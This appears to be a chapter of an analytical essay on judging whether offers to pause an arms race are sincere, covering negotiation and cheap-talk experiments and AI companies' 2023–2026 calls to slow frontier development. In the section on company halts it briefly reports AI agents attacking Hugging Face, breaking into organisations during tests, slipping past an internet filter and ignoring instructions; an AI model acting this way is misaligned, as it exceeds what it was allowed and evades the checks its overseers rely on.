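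Arms races also lack battles to show which side is losing. When a government loses a fortress and 43,000 men, both it and its enemy know it is in trouble. Rivals building weapons can disagree for years about who is ahead or who would gain from stopping, as American officials did in 1958. Min's reasoning suggests that such uncertainty would make insincere talks more attractive, but his data on wars cannot be used to test that.

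Arms control outcomes are also harder to score. A war has either ended or not, but talks can fall short of their stated aim and still lead to something useful. A researcher who scored the test-ban negotiations in September 1961 would have recorded a failure, two years before the same governments signed a treaty. Half of Min's rounds lasted nine days or less, while the Vienna talks on troop cuts lasted more than fifteen years, long enough for governments to change their minds several times.

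Of Min's findings, those about stalling apply best to arms control. Min advises outsiders to be very cautious about promoting a ceasefire alongside talks, since a pause in fighting gives both armies time to recover. In October 2022 Ukraine refused a Russian call for a ceasefire and negotiations because it feared that Moscow wanted time to conscript more soldiers and prepare a new offensive. According to Min, Russian sources later confirmed that this had been the plan. A pause in weapons building raises the same worry, and violations can be harder to detect. Soldiers can usually tell when the other side has started shooting again, while a government may need inspectors to learn that a rival has resumed building missiles.

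Min also applies his theory to nuclear diplomacy, but through individual examples rather than a count. In 2021, talks to revive the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme repeatedly stalled. He suggests that Iran's supreme leader may have been waiting for a new hard-line president to take office in August, which would strengthen Iran's bargaining position. If so, Iran was delaying to gain an advantage, but it may still have wanted an agreement.

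His other example is Donald Trump's two summits with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018 and 2019. Officials normally settle key terms before a summit, but theirs had not agreed on what "denuclearization" meant. Min takes this as evidence that both leaders cared more about being seen to talk than about making progress. They may also have believed that they could settle in person what their officials could not.

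## Experiments on how a rival's offers are judged

Min's data cannot show how many talks failed because one side disbelieved a sincere offer. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by changing one feature of an offer (what it contains, who seems to have made it or what its maker stands to gain) and seeing whether people judge it differently.

### The same plan under different names

While Reagan and Gorbachev were in office, the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues stopped Americans in the street and asked them about a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and give up the rest of their nuclear weapons over the next fifteen years or so. Gorbachev had proposed a similar plan in January 1986. The researchers told some people that the plan was Gorbachev's, others that it was Reagan's, and the rest that it came from neutral analysts.

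Of the people who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90% considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% of those who thought it came from analysts and 44% of those who thought it came from Gorbachev. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, discussed this tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The effect might be smaller among officials who can study the details, since the people in the experiment were stopped in the street and had little except the name to judge the plan by.

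Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, ran similar tests with participants who were living through the conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

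Some participants distrusted their own government in the same way. When the researchers attributed a proposal to the Israeli government, which was dovish at the time, Jewish hawks thought it was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not.

In a third study, Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote it. Suppose Norra offers to halt "submarine construction". A reader who trusts Norra may assume that this includes work in a covered dock, while one who distrusts Norra may assume that it doesn't. They would then disagree about the offer because they understood its terms differently. Sessen could settle that part of the dispute by asking Norra what the phrase covers.

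An opponent's reply can also change how people see their own side's offer. In a later experiment, reported in *The effect of news coverage*, Maoz gave Israeli Jews a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. Maoz found that their ratings of the concession depended on whether they read that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it.

### Bias or sensible inference

It can be reasonable to judge a plan partly by its author. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, points out that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can learn something from who supports it. If their enemy likes the plan, it may give the enemy an advantage that they have missed.

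A calculation shows how much of the American result this could explain. Suppose that out of every 100 disarmament plans, 40 favour the United States, 40 are even-handed and 20 favour the Soviet Union. If neutral analysts chose a plan at random, there would be an 80% chance that it was even-handed or favoured the United States. Suppose also that Gorbachev would never propose a plan that favoured the United States, and was two and a half times as likely to propose a given plan that favoured his own side as a given even-handed one. He would then propose 50 plans that favoured the Soviet Union for every 40 even-handed ones, so the chance that his plan was even-handed would be 40 in 90, or 44%.

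The calculation gives the same percentages as the survey without assuming that anyone is biased. The Americans questioned in the street may not have reasoned this way, but the survey cannot rule it out. To show bias, researchers would need to know what each person already believed about Soviet proposals and show that the name attached to a proposal changed their judgement by more than those beliefs could justify.

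The inference is a mistake when people assume that whatever helps an opponent must hurt their own side, since both sides can gain from ending an arms race. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* reports that people can overcome this mistake once they understand that an agreement favouring one side is unlikely to last long enough for anyone to carry it out.

These studies also did not measure distrust of the proposer's intentions. Stillinger's respondents said whom the plan would favour, but did not say whether they thought Gorbachev meant it. If they were right that it favoured Moscow, he had more reason to want it carried out.

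Opinion polls on pausing advanced AI need the same design to show how people would react to a rival's offer. Someone who supports an international pause may feel differently about one proposed by Beijing or a competing company. A researcher could attribute the same terms to different proposers for randomly chosen groups, and separately vary whether the rival had already stopped.

### Signals that the other side misreads

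A costly signal works only if the rival understands it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this assumption in three experiments on deterrence. He randomly assigned high resolve to some of the players who sent signals. Those players were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but the receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

The sender knows why it made the sacrifice, while the receiver has to work that out. If Norra scraps two half-built submarines, its president may think her meaning is obvious, but officials in Sessen may wonder whether the submarines had a design fault. Quek's players were trying to look tough, so his results are only indirect evidence about offers to stop. The gap between sender and receiver does not always appear, since costly signals of all four kinds did improve credibility in his later experiments. Quek notes that policymakers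 rarely mention the logic of sunk costs when they send costly signals.

Receivers can also trust a signal too much. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, had people make promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients were more likely to trust the promises that took more effort, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not say they expected such promises to be more reliable, so they seem to have responded to the effort without regarding it as evidence of trustworthiness.

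Few experiments have tested reassurance. *Quick on the Draw* observes that most work on how people read signals has concerned threats. In 2022, Kim, its author, compared the two in a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents saw real evidence of hostility when another state mobilised a small part of its army, but they did not consider it conciliatory when the state removed even a large part.

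*Quick on the Draw* calls this a negativity bias. The reaction may also be partly reasonable, because a peaceful state has little reason to mobilise, while a hostile one may withdraw troops to save money or rest them. Respondents might also think it more dangerous to trust an enemy by mistake than to distrust a friend. Whether the cause is bias or caution, a government that sincerely withdraws troops should expect much of the American public to doubt its sincerity.

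### Prior beliefs

Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun asked in *Price of Peace* (2020) who is reassured by a costly signal. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people most likely to change their minds were those who had least needed reassurance. The signals therefore deepened Americans' disagreement about Iran.

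Bayes' rule helps separate two explanations. In the earlier example, 80% of willing governments and 10% of unwilling ones would pause. The table shows how much a pause should change the beliefs of three people who all accept those percentages.

| Starting belief that Norra is willing | Belief after the pause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| 40% | 84% | 44 points |
| 80% | 97% | 17 points |

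The person who starts at 5% still thinks Norra is probably bluffing, and she has made no error. But her belief has changed more than that of the person who starts at 80%. So different starting beliefs can explain why hawks remain doubtful after a costly signal, but not why their beliefs change less than doves' do, unless the hawks started out almost certain.

The other explanation is that hawks read the act differently. If the first person thinks that 70% of unwilling governments would pause too, perhaps to trick their rivals, her belief rises only from 5% to about 6%. She may have good grounds for this view, or she may have adopted it because it protects what she already believed. Kertzer and his colleagues favour the latter explanation, which psychologists call motivated scepticism. In either case, a bigger sacrifice by Norra will help persuade her only if she thinks an unwilling government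 would be less likely to make it.

### When talk works in the laboratory

Robert Aumann's argument that talk conveys nothing in the stag hunt is easier to test than theories about real governments, because experimenters can set the payoffs. Two groups of researchers tested it in the 1990s and got different results.

Clark and colleagues recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each played ten rounds on a computer, with a new partner every round. Half played Aumann's game. The rest played a similar game in which a player who built got the same payoff whatever the partner did, and so had no temptation to mislead the partner. In some sessions, both partners announced their intentions before choosing.

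In the second game, announcements raised the share of pairs in which both players stopped from 2% to 70%. In Aumann's game, they raised it only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Players in both games usually promised to stop, but they kept the promise 87% of the time in the second game and 45% of the time in Aumann's. Announcements also left more players exposed in Aumann's game, where one player stopped while the other built in 47% of pairs, up from 27% without announcements.

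Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a much better result with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates. In each pair, one player indicated an intended move on a form, and the other read it before choosing. The experiment used Aumann's payoffs and two less risky versions.

| Experiment | Condition | Both players stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's game | No messages | 5.5% |
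| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's game | Both send a message, then choose | 18.5% |
| Charness, all versions | No messages | 16% |
| Charness, all versions | One sends a message, then chooses | 86% |
| Charness, one version | One chooses, then sends a message | 38% |

When senders wrote their messages before choosing, 94% of those who promised to stop did so. That is above the 7/8 needed to make stopping worthwhile in Aumann's game, so the receivers who trusted the messages were right to. The amount of risk hardly affected how often both players stopped.

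Charness also had some senders choose before they wrote. These senders had no more reason to lie than the others, since all senders wanted the receiver to stop. Yet 43% of those who claimed to have chosen to stop had chosen to build. The six groups in this condition also differed widely from one another. Two cooperated almost every time, two soon gave up on cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Perhaps the order made people notice that a message could be self-serving. The order may matter for arms control too, because a government that has already paid for next year's submarines is like a sender who chose first.

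A third test shows that participants would lie readily when lying paid. Charness had another group play the prisoner's dilemma with the same written messages. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about one in ten of those promises. Receivers seldom believed them.

The payoffs do not explain why Barcelona and Manchester differed. When Charness used the exact payoffs from Manchester with one-way written messages, both players stopped in 84% of pairs. Several other things differed between the experiments:

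- **Direction.** In Manchester both players sent messages at once, and a player may find it harder to interpret a promise while making one. But in an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, on a game without Aumann's temptation, two-way messages worked better than one-way messages, with 90% of pairs cooperating against 53%.
- **Medium.** A mark on paper may feel more binding than a key on a computer, although it bound almost nobody in the prisoner's dilemma.
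- **Participants.** Students in Barcelona may have expected one another to believe a promise, while those in Manchester did not. In a stag hunt such expectations can decide the outcome.

Nobody has shown which of these mattered most, but the two experiments show that Aumann's reasoning describes some groups well and others badly, even when the payoffs are the same.

### Why a broken promise may have been sincere

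A player who says she will stop and then builds may have planned to deceive her partner, or she may have meant what she said and then lost her nerve. In the Manchester game without Aumann's temptation, three quarters of the players who promised to stop and then built had just learned that their partner intended to build. They had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, and stopping would probably have left them with nothing.

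The same thing can happen between governments. If Norra makes a sincere offer, but Sessen calls it a trick and announces more submarines, Norra may build more too. Hawks in Sessen will then take Norra's buildup as proof that they were right, even though their own disbelief led to it.

Osgood designed GRIT to survive a period of disbelief like this. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested it over several years in laboratory games, where participants often played many rounds against an opponent he had programmed. He found that announcing a cooperative move in advance increased cooperation, and that repeated conciliatory acts built trust. These findings are encouraging for a government whose first gesture gets no answer. But Lindskold's programmed opponents carried out the conciliatory acts they announced. His results therefore show that people can learn to trust a reliable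 partner, not that they could have distinguished that partner from one waiting to betray them.

### What a rival's disbelief reveals

Suppose an outside observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Norra's offer is sincere, then hears Sessen dismiss it as a bluff. How much the observer should learn from this depends on how often Sessen dismisses sincere offers.

| Sincere offers that Sessen dismisses | Insincere offers that Sessen dismisses | Chance the offer is sincere, after Sessen dismisses it |
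|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 27% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |

Sessen's disbelief would be strong evidence if it rarely doubted a sincere offer. Experiments suggest that rivals often doubt sincere offers too, which is closer to the last row. Americans rated the same nuclear plan much lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev, and they were unimpressed when a state removed a large part of its army. Receivers in a Barcelona experiment were better at telling which messages to trust. They believed most of the honest messages in the stag hunt and few of the promises in the prisoner's dilemma, but they could see the sender's payoffs. Officials have to guess at a rival's payoffs, and may be judging its offers after decades of hostility.

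A government may also call an offer a bluff because it does not want a halt itself. Washington had reason to do so in 1955, if Evangelista is right that it preferred to keep its weapons whatever Moscow did. Participants in an experiment can say anonymously what they believe, but a foreign ministry's public statement about a rival's motives may be a negotiating tactic.

The observer can learn more from the reasons Sessen gives. When NATO dismissed Putin's missile moratorium in 2019, it pointed to missiles it said Russia had already deployed. Other governments could look for those missiles without relying on NATO's opinion of Putin. If Sessen gives no reason except its low opinion of Norra, the observer should keep its estimate close to 40%.

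## AI companies' calls for a pause, 2023–2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are racing one another, and since 2023 several of their leaders have called for everyone to slow down. Critics have answered much as Sessen's foreign minister answered Norra. No company has released its internal documents, so outsiders can judge these calls only by their wording and by what each company did next.

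### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include every important developer, but named no one to verify it. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the letter has collected more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

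The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Most signatories had no laboratory to pause, so their signatures show concern but not a willingness to make a sacrifice.

Musk was a special case because he had incorporated an AI company, xAI, on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter appeared. He announced it in July. This looks like bad faith, but it does not suggest that he wanted the leading companies to refuse. He stood to gain if they agreed, because a newcomer could have trained anything up to the level of GPT-4 while they paused. But his founding of xAI does raise doubt about whether he would have respected the limit once his own company reached it.

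### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy under which it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The policy did not require any rival to stop first, and Anthropic itself would judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

Keeping its promise to pause could have meant losing ground to competitors, so Anthropic's commitment looked binding. But the company could rewrite the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

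A sceptic can say that Anthropic gave up the promise that might have hurt it, then four months later called for a pause that depended on everyone else joining. Anthropic can answer that it had come to think pausing alone would not make anyone safer. Both accounts fit the change, and on either one, outsiders now have less reason to rely on any pledge that a company can amend by itself.

### From a pause to "pacing"

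On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors with little human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of frontier AI, the most capable models.

Under the report's strict conditions, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification was possible but conceded that AI would be harder to check than nuclear weapons.

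In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which echoed the title of a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and linked to it. The essay said "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but added that this did not mean halting training (Amodei, 2026). Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He was also worried by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

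Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei noted that some coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

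| Call | Who must act | On what condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories pause for six months | All important developers take part | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023–2026 | Anthropic pauses | Its safeguards fall behind | Anthropic |
| *When AI Builds Itself*, June 2026 | Leading laboratories in several countries slow or pause | All do so on the same terms | A system still to be designed |
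| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Frontier companies slow down but keep training | Common limits need agreement between companies | Embedded evaluators |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

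Unlike his rivals, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his own company's decision to hold back a model. The rivals' agreement reveals less about their intentions, because a company that planned to keep racing could have posted the same words.

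### The case for insincerity

The sceptics' most vivid evidence is the timing. In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. On 4 June it published the report that called for the option to pause, and on 9 June it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai think the report served two audiences. Its disclosure that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software was a warning to governments, but investors could read it as proof of a technical lead. The analysts also complain that Anthropic was vague about its willingness to slow its own work. They note that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter, and that the Financial Times reported on 5 June that Anthropic had sent engineers to help an American intelligence agency plan offensive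 cyber operations.

Others focus on who would benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that Anthropic wanted regulation to protect its position and suppress cheaper open-source models. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst, asked whether the company hoped to freeze the competition while it was ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

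Anthropic's offer also required every leading laboratory in the United States and China to agree. In June, Tech Trenches, whose *Same Song, New Ticker* returned to the subject in December, described the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Norra's president could safely bluff as long as acceptance was unlikely, and few offers seem less likely to be accepted than this one. On this view, Anthropic could get credit for proposing a pause with almost no risk of having to carry one out.

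Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, called the June report a "bait and switch". He said its evidence showed programming tools speeding up work under human supervision, which is very different from machines that improve themselves.

### How much the calendar and the motives prove

The timing is less striking than it looks, because Anthropic so often had a product launch or a financing step under way. These events included a filing on 1 June, model releases on 9 June, 22 September and 9 November, the public prospectus on 26 October and the listing on 19 November. Of the 183 days from June to November, 90 fell within eleven days of at least one of these dates. If Anthropic had picked three days at random for its June report, its September essay and a sequel on 30 November, there would have been about a 12% chance that all three fell that close. The eleven-day window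 also favours the sceptics, because it is just wide enough to include the sequel.

Anthropic may still have chosen its dates with investors in mind, as both superpowers chose theirs in 1958 with their nuclear test series in mind. That would show that the company wanted the publicity, but it could also have wanted a slowdown.

The argument about incumbents has a similar weakness. If Sacks is right that Anthropic wants rules to protect its lead, the company has good reason to want governments to accept its proposals. His charge is a good reason to examine the terms closely, as Moscow did with the Baruch Plan.

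Marcus was disputing whether the warning was true, and people can sincerely believe a false one. There is now some outside evidence on his point from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent August to October inside Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that METR found models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. Most of that contribution came from AI assisting researchers, as Marcus had said, and METR called some of its evidence very hard to interpret.

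Anthropic's new models are also poor evidence of bad faith, because the company had said it would stop if others did, and nobody else stopped. When Khrushchev halted nuclear tests in 1958, he likewise reserved the freedom to resume if others kept testing.

Whether a company should stop even if its rivals don't is a separate dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that almost none of the people who campaign for a pause want one country to stop alone. It quotes David Krueger, the main speaker at a recent round of protests, whose plan begins with company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sides with a group that wants the companies to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it,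 whatever rivals do. A company could reject Häggström's argument and still be sincere about a joint pause.

Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. On 12 June, eight days after Anthropic's report, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer while protesting that their safeguards were strong. Nothing shows that the report caused the order. But a company that tells governments its technology may escape control risks that one will believe it and restrict its products. It would be odd for a company to take that risk in the month of a stock-market filing if it only wanted to please investors.

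Anthropic had accepted losses over its principles before. Early in 2026 it refused to drop its bans on the Defense Department using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Federal agencies then had to stop using its products, which Anthropic said would reduce its revenue for the year by billions of dollars. Fudan University's analysts see the bans as part of the company's brand, though keeping them was expensive. The dispute concerned military uses, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop training models.

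### Would Anthropic want a yes?

The important question is what Anthropic would do if every rival agreed to pause. Amodei came close to answering it in November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not, "we would stop". A pause that included China would remove the first reason but leave the other two. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say outright whether he would favour a pause that bound all the relevant parties, and suspects he would not.

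This statement is in tension with the June report, which favored having the option to pause, but the two are compatible because someone can want that option without wanting to use it immediately. The report was probably not an offer to stop as soon as rivals did. By the autumn Amodei was asking for a slower race, and he had a motive to want one. In September he argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

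### What the companies stopped

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work that mattered to them. Several of the halts affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and others affected testing or release.

| Announced or reported, 2026 | What the company stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning intended for products | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
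| August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same attack, and fears about a new model's hacking skills |
| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent had slipped past an internet filter |
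| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions |
| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The details of the August halts come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the broader September pause to the filter incident, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed American government websites. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

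Every halt before November followed an accident or an alarming test. A company with no interest in a general slowdown would also stop a system that had just broken into another firm, if only to avoid lawsuits and regulators. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company really wants the industry to slow down. If 90% of companies that want this would stop after such an accident, and 80% of the others would too, seeing the company stop should raise the estimate only to 43%. These percentages are guesses, but the rates at which the two groups would stop have to be close together.

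OpenAI's September pause is somewhat better evidence, because it went beyond the training run in which the agent had misbehaved. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and used this to argue for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the same uncertainty leads reluctant governments to arm.

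The companies used these pauses to repair their own systems. None of the pauses was the kind of invitation to rivals that Osgood recommended, so a rival that kept training had not turned down an offer.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is the best candidate for a costly signal. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay puts almost half of that lead at risk. The company may also wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January"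 (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Reassigning staff is harder to fake than a date on a plan, because all those people would know if they had not been moved.

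Tech Trenches asks how outsiders could tell that Anthropic had paused. They never saw the original schedule and will not see the training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects have also continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

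Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and listed this among the risks to the business. Companies can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

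But the prospectus also says Anthropic delayed because it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model. Even a company that cared only about profit might wait six weeks to protect its most valuable asset. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up speed for security, but weaker evidence that it wants the whole industry to slow down.

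Anthropic also began an experiment more directly related to self-improving AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is accepting 16% to 23% of that wait without a matching promise from its rivals.

Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. If disaster is six model generations away, he calculates, six such waits would gain only 84 days. By the same calculation, the waits Amodei proposes for the law would gain 360 to 540 days, but Anthropic says it will wait that much longer only if everyone else has to. A short wait may be a cautious first step or an easy substitute for a longer one, and 14 days is too short to tell which.

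### Who could make them stop

By early December no leading company had voluntarily given an outsider the power to stop its training. Anthropic came closest in October, when it gave METR access to its internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

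Anthropic has given inspectors, including METR, partial access to its work. If the company broke a promise to pause, METR would be much more likely than an outsider to notice, so Anthropic's promises are easier to believe than they were in June. But the company chooses its inspectors. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence in METR's November report that METR had found most informative. Coe and Vaynman's problem applies here, because the information an inspector needs may also be what a competitor would most like to know.

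METR can publish its findings, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September, does not compel Anthropic to stop either, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI's November statement has a related gap, because it set no numerical limit on AI capability and named nobody to enforce one. The company said it "would rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human abilities, than lose human control of it, and asked every leading developer to say the same. Each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own figures, which would help rivals compare their progress.

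In June, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. By November, he also wanted regulators to be able to halt training and internal use. Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, which a company seeking only good publicity might prefer to avoid.

Anthropic's proposal to Congress was weaker. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and it would have had to show an imminent danger of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above a billion dollars. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After critics objected, an Anthropic official said the company would revise that part, and in the November essay Amodei wrote that states should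 generally be free to go further than federal law. The company may have changed its position in those six weeks, or it may have asked Congress for what it thought could pass. Its lobbying on the next draft will be better evidence than either document, because legislators could give Anthropic what it asks for.

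## How Washington and Beijing read each other's AI proposals

The last step in Amodei's plan to slow the AI race was an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all China's. Chinese officials and state newspapers attacked the plan within days. The American government rejected it too, and American analysts had already warned that Beijing's own proposals on AI were a trap.

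### Beijing's answer to the slowdown call

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. Two days later, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. China Daily, another state newspaper, accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Tom's Hardware) reported that China Daily also complained that a global safety plan without China was not really global.

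China's Foreign Ministry said only that fear-mongering and confrontation would get in the way of governing AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article (Qi, 2026), prints that statement alongside harsher ones from Chinese experts. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." All of this was written for publication, some of it for foreign readers, so it is poor evidence of what China's leaders privately believed.

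Beijing's best argument came from the essay itself. Amodei also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes him as wanting "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". His proposals would therefore have Washington slow China down without its consent, while American companies slowed down by agreement.

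Amodei replies that a country can safely slow down only if it is well ahead. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire estimates the American lead at eight months and thinks tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. Suppose both countries are now advancing at the same pace, and American companies then halve theirs.

| American lead at the start | China's pace | Time until China draws level |
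|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Unchanged | 16 months |
| 8 months | A quarter slower | 32 months |
| 24 months | Unchanged | 48 months |

Chip controls would create time for the slowdown, so asking for both does not show that Amodei was insincere about either. But in the rows where American companies get the most time, China also stays behind longest. Beijing had good reason to reject such a plan even if it believed all the safety claims. It had another reason if it thought it was about to catch up. Qi's article suggests this by citing a Stanford report of a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models.

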